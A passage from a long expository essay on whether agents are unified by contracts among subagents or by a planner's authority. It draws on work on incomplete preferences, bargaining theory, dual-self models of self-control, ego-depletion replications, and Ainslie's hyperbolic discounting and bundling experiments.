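They present this as a sketch and list several gaps in it. John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is odd in a person, though less so if evolution or a designer fixed the preferences beforehand. If the two expect different offers, there may be no probabilities that suit them both, although they could then also bet against each other. If they learn more as they go, they will need to agree on a policy instead of a fixed ranking. The contract also has to be binding, because when chance releases David from his promise, John does worse than he would have with no contract and would like to withdraw.

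### Authority or consistency

An argument from bargaining costs predicts unity of authority, meaning that some mechanism in the mind settles many kinds of conflict. The contract argument predicts unity of choice, which doesn't require such a mechanism. Experiments showing that more capable agents choose more consistently would therefore support the contract argument, but they wouldn't show that the mechanism exists.

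The arguments also differ on what happens as the parts of a mind communicate better. The parts can then contract with each other more easily, so the mind's choices should become more consistent. An arbiter becomes less necessary, unless better communication eases command even more than it eases contracting, a possibility Coase raised about the telephone.

Even combined, the two arguments don't show that every mind becomes unified, whether by command when bargaining takes a lot of effort or by contract when it takes little. Bargaining could take too much effort for drives to agree on everything, while using an arbiter would take even more. Such a mind would keep some of its vetoes. Subagents that could merge easily may also have reasons not to.

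Unity of choice also means little unless we specify what the choices are about. *Decision Theory Doesn't Prove That Useful Strong AIs Will Doom Us All* (2026) points out that a utility function can cover an agent's actions and history as well as the resources it ends up with. Even the original committee with its vetoes then maximises some utility function, because we can give the highest score to any history in which it does what it in fact does. Soares's redescription of the market is much more modest, but it too makes the market consistent by expanding what it can have preferences about. The contract argument yields a real prediction only if the outcomes are fixed in advance, as the five toppings are.

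### Can a capable agent have gaps in its preferences?

In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley denied that anyone had proved that competent agents must maximise expected utility. He distinguishes a gap in someone's preferences from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gains an extra dollar, but someone with a preference gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if a dollar is added to the egg.

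This second person seems open to a money pump, since she might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. Thornley answers that she can follow a simple policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She has turned down the egg with the dollar, so she will not accept the egg alone, and she keeps the album. He shows that this policy never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can reason backwards from them. One critic of the essay thought that completeness was a reasonable assumption and asked for a realistic example of a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences.

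Thornley's policy protects an agent from paying for what it could have kept, but John and David's problem is that they miss a gain. Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, extended the defence to missed gains. He adapted a rule from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* by the philosopher Richard Bradley (2015), who holds that rationality does not require complete preferences. Petersen's agent compares whole plans, discards any that are worse than another available plan by its present or earlier preferences, and picks freely from the rest. He proved that such an agent never follows a plan that is strictly worse, by its own preferences, than another it could have followed, even when it is uncertain what will happen.

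In Petersen's view, Wentworth and Lorell reach their conclusion by assuming an agent that looks only one step ahead and refuses every swap it does not positively prefer. An agent that looked further ahead could accept anchovy in order to swap it for pepperoni later.

Petersen argues that repeated choices do not close the gaps in an agent's preferences if the agent foresees those choices. A mule that cannot compare hay with water, for example, picks one arbitrarily. Once it is walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this does not mean that it preferred hay. Unforeseen options can close some gaps in practice, but Petersen proved a limit to this. If options can be compared within groups but not between them, at least one option from each group remains open to free choice, however many decisions the agent makes.

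In the discussion of Petersen's post, Wentworth replied that an agent of this kind settles on a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. He thought the gaps in its preferences had closed at the first moment instead of gradually. Petersen answered that a single choice does not reveal a preference. Someone who takes the album today may take the egg and the dollar when offered the same choice tomorrow, and a model that gave her complete preferences would get this wrong.

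In the pizza example, the randomised contract makes the pair act as if David's utility counted double. If both promises always took effect, the pair would act as if their utilities counted equally, which gives 3 for mushroom, 5 for pepperoni, 4 for anchovy and 8 for sausage. Either contract makes them look like a maximiser, as Wentworth would expect, but their original preferences don't determine which maximiser they become.

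Petersen's theorems also concern a single agent with gaps, not a group whose members want different things. He accepts that if such an agent were built from subagents, deals among them would be a major obstacle to making its gaps last. If drives are like John and David, each can still gain from a contract, though a single agent with the same gaps would not need one.

It is less clear that a single agent would gain anything from randomising. For any given series of offers, the contract may replace mushroom with anchovy, anchovy with pepperoni, or pepperoni with anchovy, but it never directly replaces mushroom with pepperoni. The agent has no preference about any of these changes, so it could consider the results one at a time and see no reason to sign. Tomi Francis and Johan Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that in such cases an agent should prefer the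 gamble with the better overall chances. If they are right, the contract is an improvement even for an agent that isn't made up of parts like John and David.

### Private information

Unlike John and David, traders often don't know each other's tastes. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this can prevent efficient trade. Suppose a seller and a buyer each value a painting at some figure between £0 and £100. Every figure is equally likely, and each person knows only their own. They ought to trade whenever the buyer values the painting more, which happens half the time. But the seller has a reason to exaggerate and the buyer to understate. If both are free to walk away and nobody subsidises the deal, no set of rules will bring about every worthwhile trade. The best rules let them trade only when the buyer's figure is at least £25 higher than the seller's,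 which happens about 28% of the time and captures about 84% of the possible gain.

Drives may be in a similar position. In Alonso and colleagues' model of attention, for example, each brain system has private information about its own needs. If these systems can misreport their needs, they will sometimes fail to reach contracts that would have benefited both sides.

Capable subagents might avoid the theorem's result with contracts that disclose private information only on agreed conditions. But making such contracts would probably take a lot of resources, and finding worthwhile trades also takes computation. The contract argument depends on bargaining taking few resources, which would then no longer be true.

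The theorem gives some support to authority, because it applies only when each side is free to refuse. In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet described a scheme that secures every worthwhile trade if the parties have to take part. The parts of a mind cannot leave, so an arbiter could in principle impose such a scheme on them. However, the scheme rewards honest reports with payments, and nobody has found a means of payment in the brain.

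### Who does the thinking?

Even if bargaining were free and everyone were honest, somebody would have to work out what to propose. The essayist Gwern, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, calls a market "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine". It compares offers that people have already thought of. A company can hire a contractor to clean its offices, but the contractor must then decide who cleans which room and when, and is unlikely to do that by holding an auction among the janitors. Gwern concludes that at some level, something other than a market has to do the thinking.

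Planners can be badly wrong, however, and Gwern argues that markets survive because they test plans. He describes many systems as having two levels. A fast inner process plans and learns, and a slow outer test, such as bankruptcy or death, eventually removes planners that pursue the wrong things. The outer test is reliable but provides very little information. A company that made billions of decisions and learned only whether it had gone bankrupt would have one bit of information with which to judge them all.

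Gwern's evidence for the advantage of inner learning comes from machine learning. One way to train a program to play video games is to make random variations of it and build the next version from those that score well. Another is to adjust the program's individual decisions based on how each game ended. In one comparison, this second method needed only a third to a tenth as much experience. A program called PILCO also learns a model of its surroundings to plan with. It can learn to balance a pole on a cart in about ten attempts, while standard methods may struggle to do so in 10,000. But PILCO needs so much computing power that it cannot handle problems much harder than this one.

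A 2018 project at the AI company DeepMind combined both levels. It trained 30 agents to play capture-the-flag in a version of the video game Quake. During each game, the agents earned points for events such as taking a flag, and learned from them. After the games, the training program replaced agents that kept losing matches, even if they had collected points, with altered copies of better ones. It also changed how much reward the agents received for each kind of event.

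Gwern thinks competition works poorly as a test of companies because they cannot copy themselves, and a well-run company that starts a new one has no reliable way to make it well run too. Organisms pass on their design, so if he is right, natural selection gives a better reason to think surviving minds are well organised than competition gives to think surviving firms are.

This supports planning inside minds, but the planner need not be an arbiter. Coase's answer to Knight still applies, because a planner can offer advice without the power to enforce it. In the Quake experiment, too, selection acted on whole agents, not on rival drives within each one. A mind could have several planners, each good at a different kind of problem, and a much simpler process for weighing their proposals.

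## The view that self-control is management of short-sighted parts by a planner

Some economists model self-control as a far-sighted planner in the mind managing short-sighted parts, much as the owner of a firm manages its staff. These are the most detailed models of a mind with an arbiter, and they can be tested against data because they concern everyday matters such as saving and eating.

### Planners and doers

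*An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Thaler and Shefrin, 1981) describes a person as an organisation with a planner and a series of doers. The planner cares about the person's whole life. Each doer is in charge for a short time and cares only about enjoyment during that time. Shefrin (2025) regards this as the first formal economic model to explain one person's decisions with two systems.

Without a planner, the first doer would spend everything the person owned or could borrow. The problem would be one of self-control rather than calculation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) noted that self-control problems can stop people from carrying out the best plan even when they can work out what it is.

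The planner can control the doers in two ways. It can change their incentives, so that they still choose but enjoy overspending less. Guilt does this, and so does keeping a record of every purchase. Or it can make rules that remove options. A pension scheme takes money before it reaches the current account, and some people let themselves borrow only for a house. Firms use both methods with managers, paying them bonuses and forbidding them to spend more than a certain amount without approval. Both methods have drawbacks. Guilt spoils meals that a dieter eats anyway, and a rule against touching savings may be a nuisance in an emergency.

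Thaler and Shefrin drew their evidence from saving. If people simply planned their spending over a lifetime, someone whose employer put £1,000 a year into their pension would save about £1,000 less elsewhere. Phillip Cagan and George Katona found in the 1960s that Americans with pensions did not save less in other ways, and sometimes saved more. This makes sense if the doers cannot reach the pension money, but people who like saving may also choose jobs with pensions. Raj Chetty and colleagues largely avoided this problem in 2014 by following Danish workers as they changed employers. When the new employer paid more into a pension, most of the increase added to the worker's total saving. They attributed this to people who paid little attention to their savings, an explanation that doesn't require a planner.

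Stronger evidence for a planner comes from people who restrict themselves. In a 2006 experiment, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered customers of a Philippine bank an account that locked up their money until they reached a date or balance they had chosen. It paid no extra interest, yet 28% accepted. After a year, savings had grown by about 80 percentage points more among all customers offered the account than in a control group. Someone with no self-control problem would have little reason to want such an account, except perhaps to keep the money from relatives.

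### The price of control

In *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (2004), Drew Fudenberg and David Levine model the planner as a long-run self who acts alongside a series of short-run selves. They all enjoy the same things, but the short-run selves ignore the future. The long-run self moves first and can change what the short-run self wants, though doing so reduces the enjoyment of both. The short-run self then chooses whatever it now wants most.

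In the simplest version, the cost is proportional to the enjoyment given up. If *u*(*a*) is the enjoyment that action *a* gives now, *F*(*a*) is the value of its later consequences, and *u*\* is the enjoyment of the most tempting option, the value of an action is

*V*(*a*) = *u*(*a*) + *F*(*a*) − γ × (*u*\* − *u*(*a*)),

where γ measures how hard self-control is.

Suppose a student can go to a party, which is worth 10 now and nothing later, or revise for an exam, which is worth 4 now and 8 later. Revising has the higher total, 12 against 10, but it means giving up 6 of enjoyment now. If γ is 0.5, the self-control this requires lowers the value of revising by 3, to 9, so she goes to the party. If γ were below one third, she would revise.

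If she has to accept or decline the invitation a week ahead, neither answer affects how much she enjoys the day she gives it. She therefore has no temptation to resist, and she declines. The model explains why people make patient choices about next year and impatient ones about today. It also explains why they pay to commit themselves, since declining early is worth 2 more to her than deciding on the night.

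This pair of selves behaves like one agent because the short-run self always picks what it currently wants and never acts strategically. The long-run self can therefore obtain any action by accepting the smallest loss of utility that makes that action the most attractive. It then chooses the action that is best after subtracting this loss. Fudenberg and Levine proved that every equilibrium of the game between the selves corresponds to a solution of this optimisation problem, and vice versa.

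If the value people get from spending rises with its logarithm, the model predicts that they save a share δ / (1 + γ(1 − δ)) of their wealth in each period, where δ is the weight they give to the next period relative to this one. With δ at 0.9 and no cost of control (γ = 0), they spend 10% of their wealth each period. With γ at 1, they spend about 18%.

People can avoid having to exert self-control by deciding how much to spend where there is no temptation. Fudenberg and Levine imagine a person who visits a bank, where there is nothing to buy, and withdraws exactly the cash she means to spend that night at a club. She then needs no self-control at the club. But if she unexpectedly wins a little money there, she spends all of it, whereas she would save most of a similar gain in her bank account.

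This explains a puzzle about risk that the economist Matthew Rabin pointed out. Many people would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105. If they judged every bet by its effect on their total wealth, and refused this one at any wealth up to $350,000, then with $340,000 they would also have to refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670, which hardly anyone would do. In the model, someone with $300 in her pocket and $300,000 in the bank refuses the small bet because she compares it with her pocket money, but accepts the large one because she compares it with her wealth. Fear of thieves could also explain why she carries little cash, but not why she treats a small win at the club differently from a small win in the bank.

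### Convex costs

The cost of self-control is convex if each further unit of restraint adds more to it than the last. Fudenberg and Levine adopted convex costs because of an experiment that Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin published in 1999. Participants memorised a two-digit or seven-digit number and walked to another room, choosing chocolate cake or fruit salad on the way. When the desserts were in front of them, 63% of those remembering seven digits chose cake, against 41% of those remembering two. When they saw only photographs, the figures were 45% and 42%, which is not a reliable difference.

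If memorising a number and resisting cake draw on the same capacity, each should make the other harder. A proportional cost can fit the result only with the added assumption that γ rises with the number of digits. A convex cost explains it directly, and also predicts that a very tempting option will change how people choose among the others. In this invented example, the cost of control is the square of the enjoyment given up.

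| Dessert | Enjoyment now | Value now and later | Net value without cake on the menu | Net value with cake on the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 1 | 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Yogurt | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 − 1 = 7 |
| Cake | 3 | 5 | – | 5 |

The diner orders fruit when the only alternative is yogurt, but yogurt when cake is also available. With a proportional cost, adding cake would make fruit and yogurt less attractive by the same amount, so it would never make her switch from one to the other.

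One part of the diner's mind decides what she orders every time, so authority in her mind is unified. Her choices are not, because no ranking of the three desserts fits what she orders. They become consistent only if we count the effort of restraint as one of the outcomes, so here too consistency depends on what we take the choices to be about.

Convex costs also imply that people will choose fruit more often if they have only a 50% chance of getting the dessert they pick. With squared costs, halving the chance halves the benefit of fruit but cuts the cost of resisting cake to a quarter.

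### A planner that knows less than the doer

In these models, the planner knows how much the doer would enjoy each option. Brocas and Carrillo dropped this assumption. In the first version of their model, the planner cares about the future but doesn't know how valuable consumption is today. The impulsive system has that information but ignores the future. They found that the planner should allow more consumption today only in return for more work today.

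Suppose a night out always costs a woman 6 in future savings, and the enjoyment is worth 10 to her on half of all evenings and 4 on the other half. Her planner would like her to go out only on the good evenings, for an average gain of 2 an evening. But it cannot tell which evenings those are, and asking the impulsive system is useless because that system gains from going out either way. The average gain is 1 if she goes out every evening and zero if she never does.

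Now the planner makes a rule that she must do some extra work before going out. The work is unpleasant, which takes 5 from her enjoyment now, but it brings a benefit of 4 later. On a good evening she still comes out 5 ahead in immediate enjoyment, so she works and goes out. On a poor evening the unpleasantness of the work outweighs the enjoyment of going out, so she stays at home. A good evening is then worth 10 − 6 − 5 + 4 = 3 and a poor one nothing, so the average is 1.5. The planner does better than with a ban or with no rule, but worse than it would if it knew what kind of evening it was.

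Work here takes the place of money, which drives don't have. A promise of more savings would not influence a system that ignores the future, but effort can because it is unpleasant immediately. Brocas and Carrillo also used the conflict between the two systems to explain why people discount the future at all, why they do so less steeply over longer delays, and why they are more impatient about some activities than others.

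In the second version, the systems disagree about how tempting something is, not about the future. Psychologists use "incentive salience" for the way a cue can make people want something more than they will enjoy it. The informed system wants too much of the tempting thing, but it still wants more on occasions when more would be better. Its choices therefore reveal something about when more would be better, even if consumption isn't tied to work. The best rule is a limit on consumption, which the paper paraphrases as "consume what you want, just don't abuse".

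For example, suppose the best amount of wine for someone to drink in an evening is equally likely to be anything from none to four glasses, and craving always adds one. Let the harm be the square of the difference between what he drinks and the best amount. With no rule, he always drinks one glass too many, so the harm is 1. If he always drinks exactly two glasses, the average harm is 1⅓, because he ignores what he knows about the evening. With a limit of three glasses, it is ⅔. He still drinks one glass too many on evenings when the best amount is under two, but on the others he stops at three, which is right on average. A higher limit for special occasions would not work, because craving would lead him to see every evening as special.

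### Rationing between tasks

Alonso and colleagues reached a similar rule for attention without assuming that any part of the mind is short-sighted. In their model, a coordinator divides attention among three tasks, and the system responsible for each task aims only to do that task well. The coordinator has information about the needs of one task, a simple physical one such as lifting an object, but not about the needs of the two mental tasks.

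A system accepts more resources until its needs are met, so the coordinator cannot infer anything from a request for more. The coordinator can grant each system's request up to a limit, which can depend on the other system's needs but not on the system's own request. It sets the limit so that an extra unit would bring the same average benefit to a system whose needs exceed the limit as to the physical task.

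One of their examples can be put in whole numbers. Suppose each mental task needs anything from 0 to 30 units and the physical task can use the entire stock. The harm from a shortage is the square of its size, so the limit should make the expected shortages equal. If one mental task needs nothing, the limit for the other is 10. A task that reaches this limit needs 20 on average, so its expected shortage is 10, the same as the physical task's. If the first task needs 3 units, the limit for the other falls to 8. If both need a lot, each gets 6.

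The parts do not need much intelligence for this. The coordinator can send resources at a steady rate, let each system use them until it has enough, and redirect the flow when one stops. The systems need no information about each other. In one set of calculations, overall performance was about 20% worse with this method than with a fully informed coordinator, and about 60% worse when one task was simply given priority.

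The model predicts that people doing two things at once will do easy tasks perfectly and hard ones badly. A coordinator that knew every need would instead give each task somewhat fewer resources than it needs. The model also predicts that when a hard task suddenly becomes easy and another becomes hard, resources will keep going to the first for a while, because the coordinator judges present needs partly by past ones. Task-switching experiments find leftover activity in the system that mattered before, along with slower responses and more mistakes. But Alonso and colleagues knew of these findings when they built the model, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

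### Ego depletion

Fudenberg and Levine also based convex costs on the theory that self-control uses up a limited resource, an effect psychologists call ego depletion. In a 1998 experiment, Roy Baumeister and colleagues seated hungry students near freshly baked chocolate biscuits and allowed some of them to eat only radishes. These students gave up on an impossible puzzle after about 8 minutes, while those who had eaten chocolate kept trying for about 19. Later studies suggested that the resource was glucose, since sugary lemonade seemed to restore performance. Alonso and colleagues cited these studies as support for their own theory of scarce resources.

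Ego depletion has largely disappeared in larger experiments. In a 2010 review of 198 tests, the average effect was 0.62 standard deviations, which is substantial. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested more than 2,000 people using the same procedure and found an effect of 0.04. Kathleen Vohs, who had worked on the original theory, led another test of more than 3,500 people in 36 laboratories, which was published in 2021 and found an effect of 0.06. Neither figure differed reliably from zero. The two projects tried only a few of the many tasks used in this research, so other tasks may still produce some effect. But it is no longer reasonable to treat ego depletion as an established fact.

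This weakens the glucose argument more than the models. In the cake experiment, people remembered the number while they chose, whereas ego depletion concerns what happens after a task. Two simultaneous tasks can compete for attention without using up a resource. Fudenberg and Levine's main model even rules out any effect of past self-control on the utility lost by exercising it now.

### Two selves or one unusual agent

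If the pair of selves behaves like one agent, an observer may never be able to tell from choices alone that there are two. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer had already described a single person who prefers menus without tempting options, and with proportional costs Fudenberg and Levine's model satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms. The model is also hard to distinguish from a standard model of impatience. The student with a γ of 0.5 chooses between the party and revision as if she multiplied all later benefits by two thirds. In general the multiplier is 1 / (1 + γ).

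The two accounts can differ when people foresee their own future choices. Rabin and Ted O'Donoghue give an example in which a student must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The films get better each week, so the losses are 3, 5, 8 and 13. With a γ of 1, the effort of resisting the film doubles the planner's loss on the first three Saturdays, to 6, 10 and 16. The loss on the last Saturday stays at 13, because she has no choice left and so nothing to resist. She writes the report on the first Saturday, when the loss is smallest.

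An alternative model replaces the planner with a sequence of selves who each count later losses at half their value, which is the multiplier for a γ of 1. The third self would wait, since half of 13 is less than 8. The second self foresees this and writes the report, since 5 is less than half of 13. The first self can therefore leave the report to the second, and counts the loss as half of 5 instead of 3. Fudenberg and Levine knew of no experiment that tested this difference, and they pointed out that both models can produce similar delays if there is some uncertainty about the losses.

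The form of the cost is also easy to adjust. *Allocation among multiple selves*, a later model of divided minds, notes that the results depend more on this form than expected. In *Self Control, Risk Aversion, and the Allais Paradox*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) explained most of the data from laboratory choices about risk, but they had to add another choice and another parameter to their model.

Brain scans could provide evidence that isn't available from choices alone. Fudenberg and Levine relied on a 2004 study by Samuel McClure and colleagues, who found that some regions responded mainly to immediate rewards and others to all the choices. But in 2007, Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher found that the regions thought to respond mainly to immediate rewards also tracked the value of delayed ones. In 2009, Todd Hare and colleagues scanned dieters and found that activity in one region at the front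 of the brain reflected how much they valued a food. When the dieters resisted tasty but unhealthy food, a second region was more active, and activity in the first depended more on how healthy the food was.

*Value computation and modulation* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2021) builds on this result with a model in which one system computes a value and another can change it at a cost. This is close to Fudenberg and Levine's original idea of a long-run self that changes what the short-run self wants. It gives less support to the idea of two complete agents with separate plans, because the second region seems to adjust a valuation rather than produce a competing one.

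### Where the planner's goals come from

A planner that can overrule every other part needs goals of its own. Fudenberg and Levine keep these to a minimum. Their long-run self enjoys what the short-run selves enjoy and differs only in caring about all of them, so Fudenberg and Levine treat its preferences as the measure of what is good for the person. In 2016 the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected to this general approach, arguing that economists had assumed a rational agent inside each person without a psychological account of how it comes to have consistent preferences. On their view, calling the planner's wishes the person's true ones takes that consistency for granted.

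*Evolution of Self Control* (Jimenez Gomez, 2023) models the planner as an agent whose principal is natural selection acting through genes. Natural selection shapes both an impulsive system and a deliberating one, the planner. Genes cannot specify every social norm in advance, so the planner needs some freedom to use information that they lack. The principal limits this freedom by tying many decisions together. In the same way, a manager who cannot check which of ten requests are urgent may let an employee mark only three as urgent, so that a wasted mark leaves fewer for the requests that are. This partly explains how a planner could have goals that roughly serve reproduction. It also implies that the planner may have interests of its own, so putting it in charge does not end the conflict between principal and agent.

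### A hierarchy without a Coasean explanation

All these models assume a hierarchy rather than derive it from transaction costs. Thaler and Shefrin likened the planner and doer to the owners and managers of a firm. Economists study that relationship in agency theory, which is about how an owner can get good work out of a manager, not why there should be a manager.

Two of Alonso and colleagues' arguments come closer to Coase's question. The first is about whether one system should handle both mental tasks or each should have its own. A combined system divides its share well between the two tasks, but the coordinator cannot see their separate needs. They conclude that separate systems are better when the tasks matter a great deal, and a combined system when they matter little. They also argue that selfish systems may be less demanding for a brain than cooperative ones, because systems that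 served the common good would need more connections to learn what the others required. Both arguments depend on how hard it is to get information, as a transaction-cost explanation would, but both compare one hierarchy with another.

The planner models contain a possible reason for hierarchy, although it isn't presented as one. A doer that gives no weight to tomorrow won't give up its turn today in exchange for one tomorrow. Trade between present and future is then impossible, and the future can influence behaviour only if something in the present has power over the doer. But command is necessary here only because the models assume that doers are completely short-sighted. If doers care about the future even a little, they have something to bargain with, as the psychiatrist George Ainslie argues in his rival account of self-control.

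## The view that a person is a sequence of bargaining interests

The planner models don't explain where the planner gets the strength to defeat temptation, if temptation is strong enough to defeat a person's earlier plans. Ainslie and Monterosso, in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining* (2003), argue that the mind contains no such planner. In their account, people learn different behaviours for getting different rewards. These behaviours compete in an internal market, and the option with the greatest prospective reward at that moment wins. They call the behaviours learnt in pursuit of one reward an *interest*. A woman may have an interest in smoking tonight and another in being healthy at sixty. Ainslie named the study of how such interests deal with one another picoeconomics, because its scale is even smaller than that of microeconomics.

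Ainslie and Monterosso think this market has a single currency, since nobody could choose between food and sleep without some common scale. They cite brain scans in which the same reward circuits respond to juice, an attractive face and winning a dollar. A common scale lets a brain rank its options, but it does not provide the means of payment that drives seem to lack. The interest in health still cannot give some reward to the interest in smoking as compensation.

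### Why preferences reverse

Ainslie's theory rests on how the value of a reward falls with delay. In many experiments, people and animals behave roughly as if

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*),

where *V* is the present value of a reward, *A* its size, *D* the delay and *k* a measure of impatience. This curve is a hyperbola. Suppose *k* is 1 per day and a woman can have 60 now or 100 tomorrow. The 60 is worth 60 to her, but the 100 is worth only 100/2 = 50, so she takes the 60. Five days earlier, the same two rewards were worth 60/6 = 10 and 100/7 = 14.3. She therefore planned to wait, and changed her mind only when the smaller reward was close.

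Standard economic models use an exponential curve, which reduces value by the same percentage for each day of delay. If value halves every day, the choice today is again 60 against 50, but five days in advance it is 1.9 against 1.6. The ratio is always six to five, so this woman, though impatient, never changes her mind and has no conflict with herself.

Some animals act as if they foresee the change. In a 1974 experiment, Ainslie let pigeons choose between a little food at once and more food later. Some birds that consistently took the smaller amount also learned to peck a key that removed that option in advance. People do much the same when they avoid buying biscuits at the supermarket or have stomach surgery to stop themselves overeating. Ainslie's harder problem was to explain how anyone resists a temptation that is still available.

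### Choosing for a whole series

Hyperbolic curves fall steeply at first and then flatten, so distant rewards keep more of their value than on an exponential curve. This matters when someone chooses for many occasions at once, such as when the same pair of rewards recurs every five days.

| Days until the smaller reward | Value of smaller reward | Value of larger reward, one day later |
|---|---|---|
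| 0 | 60.00 | 50.00 |
| 5 | 10.00 | 14.29 |
| 10 | 5.45 | 8.33 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 5.88 |
| *Total of four* | *79.20* | *78.50* |
| 20 | 2.86 | 4.55 |
| *Total of five* | *82.06* | *83.05* |

The woman still prefers the smaller rewards if today's choice settles four occasions, but she prefers the larger ones if it settles five. With five, she loses 10 in value by waiting today and gains about 11 from the four later occasions together. Psychologists call this effect bundling. It cannot happen with an exponential curve, because each pair in the series has the same ratio of values as the first.

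In ordinary life, however, today's choice doesn't settle the later ones. The woman will choose again in five days, and the 60 will look just as good then. Ainslie answers that she has to predict what she will do, and her best evidence is what she does now. If she gives in tonight, she has reason to expect that she will give in next time, so tonight's choice is a test case for the whole series. A *personal rule*, such as never smoking indoors, defines which choices count as test cases for one another.

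Ainslie and Monterosso compare this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. When they expect to play many rounds, each may cooperate for fear of losing the other's cooperation. Here the players are the same woman on different days. Each day she gains by giving in, whatever she does on the other days, but on any day she would choose a long series of restraint over a long series of indulgence.

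The comparison is imperfect because tomorrow's self cannot punish today's self, which will no longer exist. Instead, today's self stands to lose the long-term reward, which it already values a little and which will not arrive if later selves give up.

### Lapses and rigid rules

How well a rule works depends on how much the woman thinks today's choice tells her about later ones. Suppose she faces ten choices, including today's, and restraint on the other nine is worth about 16.3 to her now. If she thinks holding out today makes that restraint 80 percentage points more likely, her expected gain is 13.1, which is more than the 10 she gives up. Then one evening she gives in. If she now thinks holding out raises the likelihood by only 50 points, the expected gain falls to 8.2, and she gives in again. The first lapse weakened her will by giving her a reason to think it was weak. Clinicians who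 treat addiction have observed such collapses and call them the abstinence violation effect.

A person can save a rule after a lapse by deciding that the occasion didn't count. A man who loses his temper with an incompetent clerk may conclude that he can't help it with clerks, though he can with everyone else. This protects the rule elsewhere, but he now expects to fail with clerks, and so he does. Ainslie and Monterosso suggest that some phobias and addictions are exceptions of this kind. A person can also save the rule by not noticing the lapse. Keeping poor track of lapses lets him indulge and still believe in the rule, which may be how people on strict diets gain weight without knowing why.

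Rules also work best when it is obvious whether a person has kept them. "No alcohol" is easier to enforce than "not too much", and money is easier to count than good company. So people may follow a rule they can enforce instead of the one that would serve them best. Ainslie and Monterosso give the example of a miser, whose strict thrift prevents him from making good investments. They think compulsive behaviour originates when an act becomes so important as a precedent that its own merits hardly matter. In extreme cases, an occasional binge may serve a person's long-term interests by giving them some relief from rules that are too narrow.

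### Experiments on bundling

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested bundling with college students in 2001. The students chose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, using money in one experiment and food in another. Some chose once a week for five weeks. Others made a single choice that covered all five weeks, and they were more willing to wait. Kirby and Guastello also told some students only that their present choice might predict their later ones. This had a smaller effect, which was statistically reliable for food but not for money.

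In *Building blocks of self-control*, Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) ran a similar test on eight rats. One lever gave 150 microlitres of sugar water after three seconds, and the other gave between 25 and 150 microlitres immediately. In some sessions each press produced one reward, and in others it produced the same reward three times in a row. Over 72 sessions, the rats chose the delayed reward more often when the rewards came in threes. The difference was clearest when the immediate reward was between 50 and 100 microlitres, since outside that range the rats mostly preferred one lever anyway.

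In most experiments on people, a bundle also contained more money in total, and people are more patient about larger sums. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, removed this problem by dividing the same totals into instalments. They asked 252 adults to choose between an imaginary $500 now and $1,000 later. With single payments, participants would wait 266 days on average for the larger sum. With three instalments they would wait 443 days for each one, and with nine instalments 715 days. Adding up hyperbolic values, using 266 days as the baseline, predicts about 407 and 653 days. The results did not differ from these predictions by a statistically reliable amount, but participants varied too much to establish that the formula is exactly right.

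*Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* (2022) reports a test on 302 smokers in which bundling had a larger effect on losses than on gains. This is encouraging for treatment because the harm from smoking is a delayed loss.

These results are good evidence that people and rats add up rewards in roughly the way the theory requires. But an experimenter who makes one choice count five times has imposed a commitment, so the rats did not need a rule. Fudenberg and Levine's planner would respond to such a commitment too. With a γ of 1, their planner takes 60 now over 100 later, because resisting the 60 reduces the value of the 100 to 40. If one choice settles two such pairs and the second is too distant to be tempting, waiting is worth 200 − 60 = 140 and taking the smaller rewards is worth 120, so the planner waits.

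The better test of Ainslie's theory is to tell people that their choices may predict one another but leave them free to choose differently. Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues included this test in *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling* (2011), a study of 30 smokers and 30 non-smokers at the University of Cape Town. Participants made four choices two weeks apart and received the money they chose. Smokers became more patient both when their first choice settled the rest and when the experimenters merely suggested treating the choices as a series. Neither condition affected non-smokers, perhaps because they already thought of their choices this way. However, the experimenters divided the smokers among three conditions, so each group was very small.

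The review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* (2019) counted four bundling experiments, three with positive results. An experimenter's suggestion may also work simply as a hint about what a sensible person would do. But other experimenters have found that people are more likely to pick a tempting snack when they see the choice as one of a series, apparently because they expect to choose the healthy one next time. Ainslie can say that these people have not treated today's choice as a test case, but he then needs to explain when people do.

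### Evidence or cause?

The philosopher Michael Bratman raised a different objection in *Planning and Temptation* (1996). He imagined a pianist who is offered wine every evening at dinner and plays worse if he drinks it. Abstaining tonight may be a sign that he will abstain tomorrow, but it is irrational to do something merely because it would be a good sign. Seldom seeing a doctor is a sign of good health, for example, but cancelling appointments does not make anyone healthy. Bratman saw no reason for the pianist to count tomorrow's benefits in favour of abstaining tonight unless tonight's choice causes tomorrow's.

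Ainslie and Monterosso reply with a thought experiment. An angel tells a smoker trying to quit that he is destined to smoke a pack a day from tomorrow. Refusing a cigarette tonight then seems pointless. If the angel instead says that he will never smoke again after today, tonight's cigarette seems harmless. He smokes in both cases, so his reason for abstaining must depend on his future being in doubt. They conclude that tonight's choice matters as a precedent, because the physical effects of one cigarette can't explain its importance.

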